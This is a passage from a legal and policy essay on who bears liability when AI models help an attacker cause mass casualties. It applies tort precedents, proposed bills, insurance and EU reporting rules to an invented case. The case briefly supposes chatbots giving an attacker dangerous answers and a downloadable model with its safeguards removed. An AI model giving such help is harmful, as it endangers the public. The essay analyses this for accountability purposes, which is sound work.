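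The two-fires rule could make both A and B responsible, but only if each answer would have been necessary without the other. That depends on what the experts are asked. If the question is whether the attacker would ever have solved the problem, C's presence on the laptop clears both developers, even though nobody knows whether he opened it. If the question is whether these 60 people would have died that day, A and B are both causes. The second question is better for the victims' families, because their relatives died in this attack, not in one that might have come months later. The developers could still argue that he would eventually have struck the same office, which might reduce the damages.

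The families have no good claim against the other two companies, because the search engine returned nothing useful and nothing shows that C helped him. An aiding claim against any of the four companies would fail unless someone at that company knew what he was planning.

### Rules for missing evidence

Courts sometimes help plaintiffs who cannot tell which defendant harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court held each shooter liable unless that shooter could show that the pellet was not his.

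This rule, called alternative liability, would help if the logs of A and B were lost and the notebook recorded only that "a chatbot" had found the fault. It does not help when the logs survive, because the families already know that both models gave the answer and are unsure whether the attacker needed either. He might have solved his problem without any defendant's help, whereas one of the hunters certainly fired the pellet. The families would also have to show that each developer had been careless, and a model can give a harmful answer despite reasonable safeguards.

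Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and decades later they could not identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, and made each pay in proportion to its sales. This was fair because all the pills were essentially the same. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply this approach to handguns, partly because guns differ and their makers do not all create the same risk.

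AI models differ even more. A chatbot with half the market might give 1 percent of the dangerous answers, while a small downloadable model with its safeguards removed gives most of them. A court could divide liability by each model's share of dangerous answers on a standard test, but attackers may not use the models in those proportions.

A more promising precedent is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that California law required. Nobody saw how they died. Because a lifeguard would have been a witness, the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths. A legislature could similarly require hosted services to keep flagged conversations for a fixed period, and make any company that failed to do so prove that its model did not contribute to the attack.

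This would give developers a reason to keep good records, but it would not solve every problem in the invented case. A's developer could meet its burden under the ordinary but-for test by producing B's log. C's developer never had logs, so a duty that covered only hosted services would favor companies that release downloadable models. A statute could instead treat models that gave the same dangerous answer as a group, and divide the damages among their developers if the group as a whole was probably necessary for the attack.

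### Proposed changes to liability

In an appendix, the Belfer report suggests two models for a new law on liability for biological risks from AI. One follows SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. As the report describes it, a developer that skipped required tests or ignored its own safety plan would be presumed negligent, but could rebut the presumption. The other is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The report compares AI models to wild animals, whose owners must pay for the injuries the animals cause even if the cage was well built.

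Neither approach removes the need to prove causation. A presumption of negligence concerns how the developer behaved, and a victim who relies on strict liability still has to connect the injury to the danger. Although that connection is usually easy to prove when a tiger bites someone, it is hard to prove when an AI model gave advice to a person who then carried out an attack. The appendix itself concludes that lawsuits should not be the main way to prevent harm from biological design tools, and favors testing before release and controlled access. It also calls on Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, does not cover what an AI model generates.

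In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months, so it avoids the gap in SB 53 that lets many smaller attacks escape the threshold. But it applies only if the models "cause" the harm, so the families in the invented case would face the same argument about A, B and C.

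NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* looks at how to divide responsibility. The developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the experiment, so none of them sees the whole risk. An infectious release can also spread across borders, making it unclear which country's courts would decide the case and whose insurance would pay. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars have paid much less attention to compensation after AI harm than to preventing it.

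NTI notes that insurers can encourage precautions through their prices and conditions. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that did not keep flagged conversations. That would be quicker than waiting for legislation, but insurers need to estimate how often they will have to pay, and no court has yet given them a basis for doing so for attacks of this kind.

Members of Congress have proposed the opposite of what developers might want. The senators who pressed for civil and criminal liability in September argued that it would give companies more reason to prevent misuse, Law360 reported. In October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The bill would not help much in cases like Palm Springs unless it also changed how victims prove causation.

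Other proposals would limit developers' liability in return for good conduct. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes to protect developers that submit their models to independent testing and fix the risks it finds. A 2026 Illinois bill would shield a developer from liability for mass-casualty harm if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. SecureBio's condition is better because it requires developers to fix problems, whereas a company could publish a report about a danger without fixing it. Either shield would spare courts the hardest questions about causation, but victims would bear the losses from any attack that got past the safeguards.

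### Reporting before anyone has proved causation

A developer may have to report an incident long before a court could decide who caused it. Under the EU's AI Act, this duty applies even when an AI system leads to serious harm only "indirectly." That can include harm that results from a person's decision, so an attacker's crime would not necessarily excuse the developer from reporting. The Act also sets a low standard of proof for high-risk systems, whose providers must report once they find a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

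The EU's Code of Practice uses a similar standard for the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer that signs it must send a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model led to the death. In the Las Vegas case, OpenAI could have argued that public information did not lead to anything. In the invented case, the developers of A and B would have to report once they found the conversations, even though each could later argue in court that the other's answer would have been enough.
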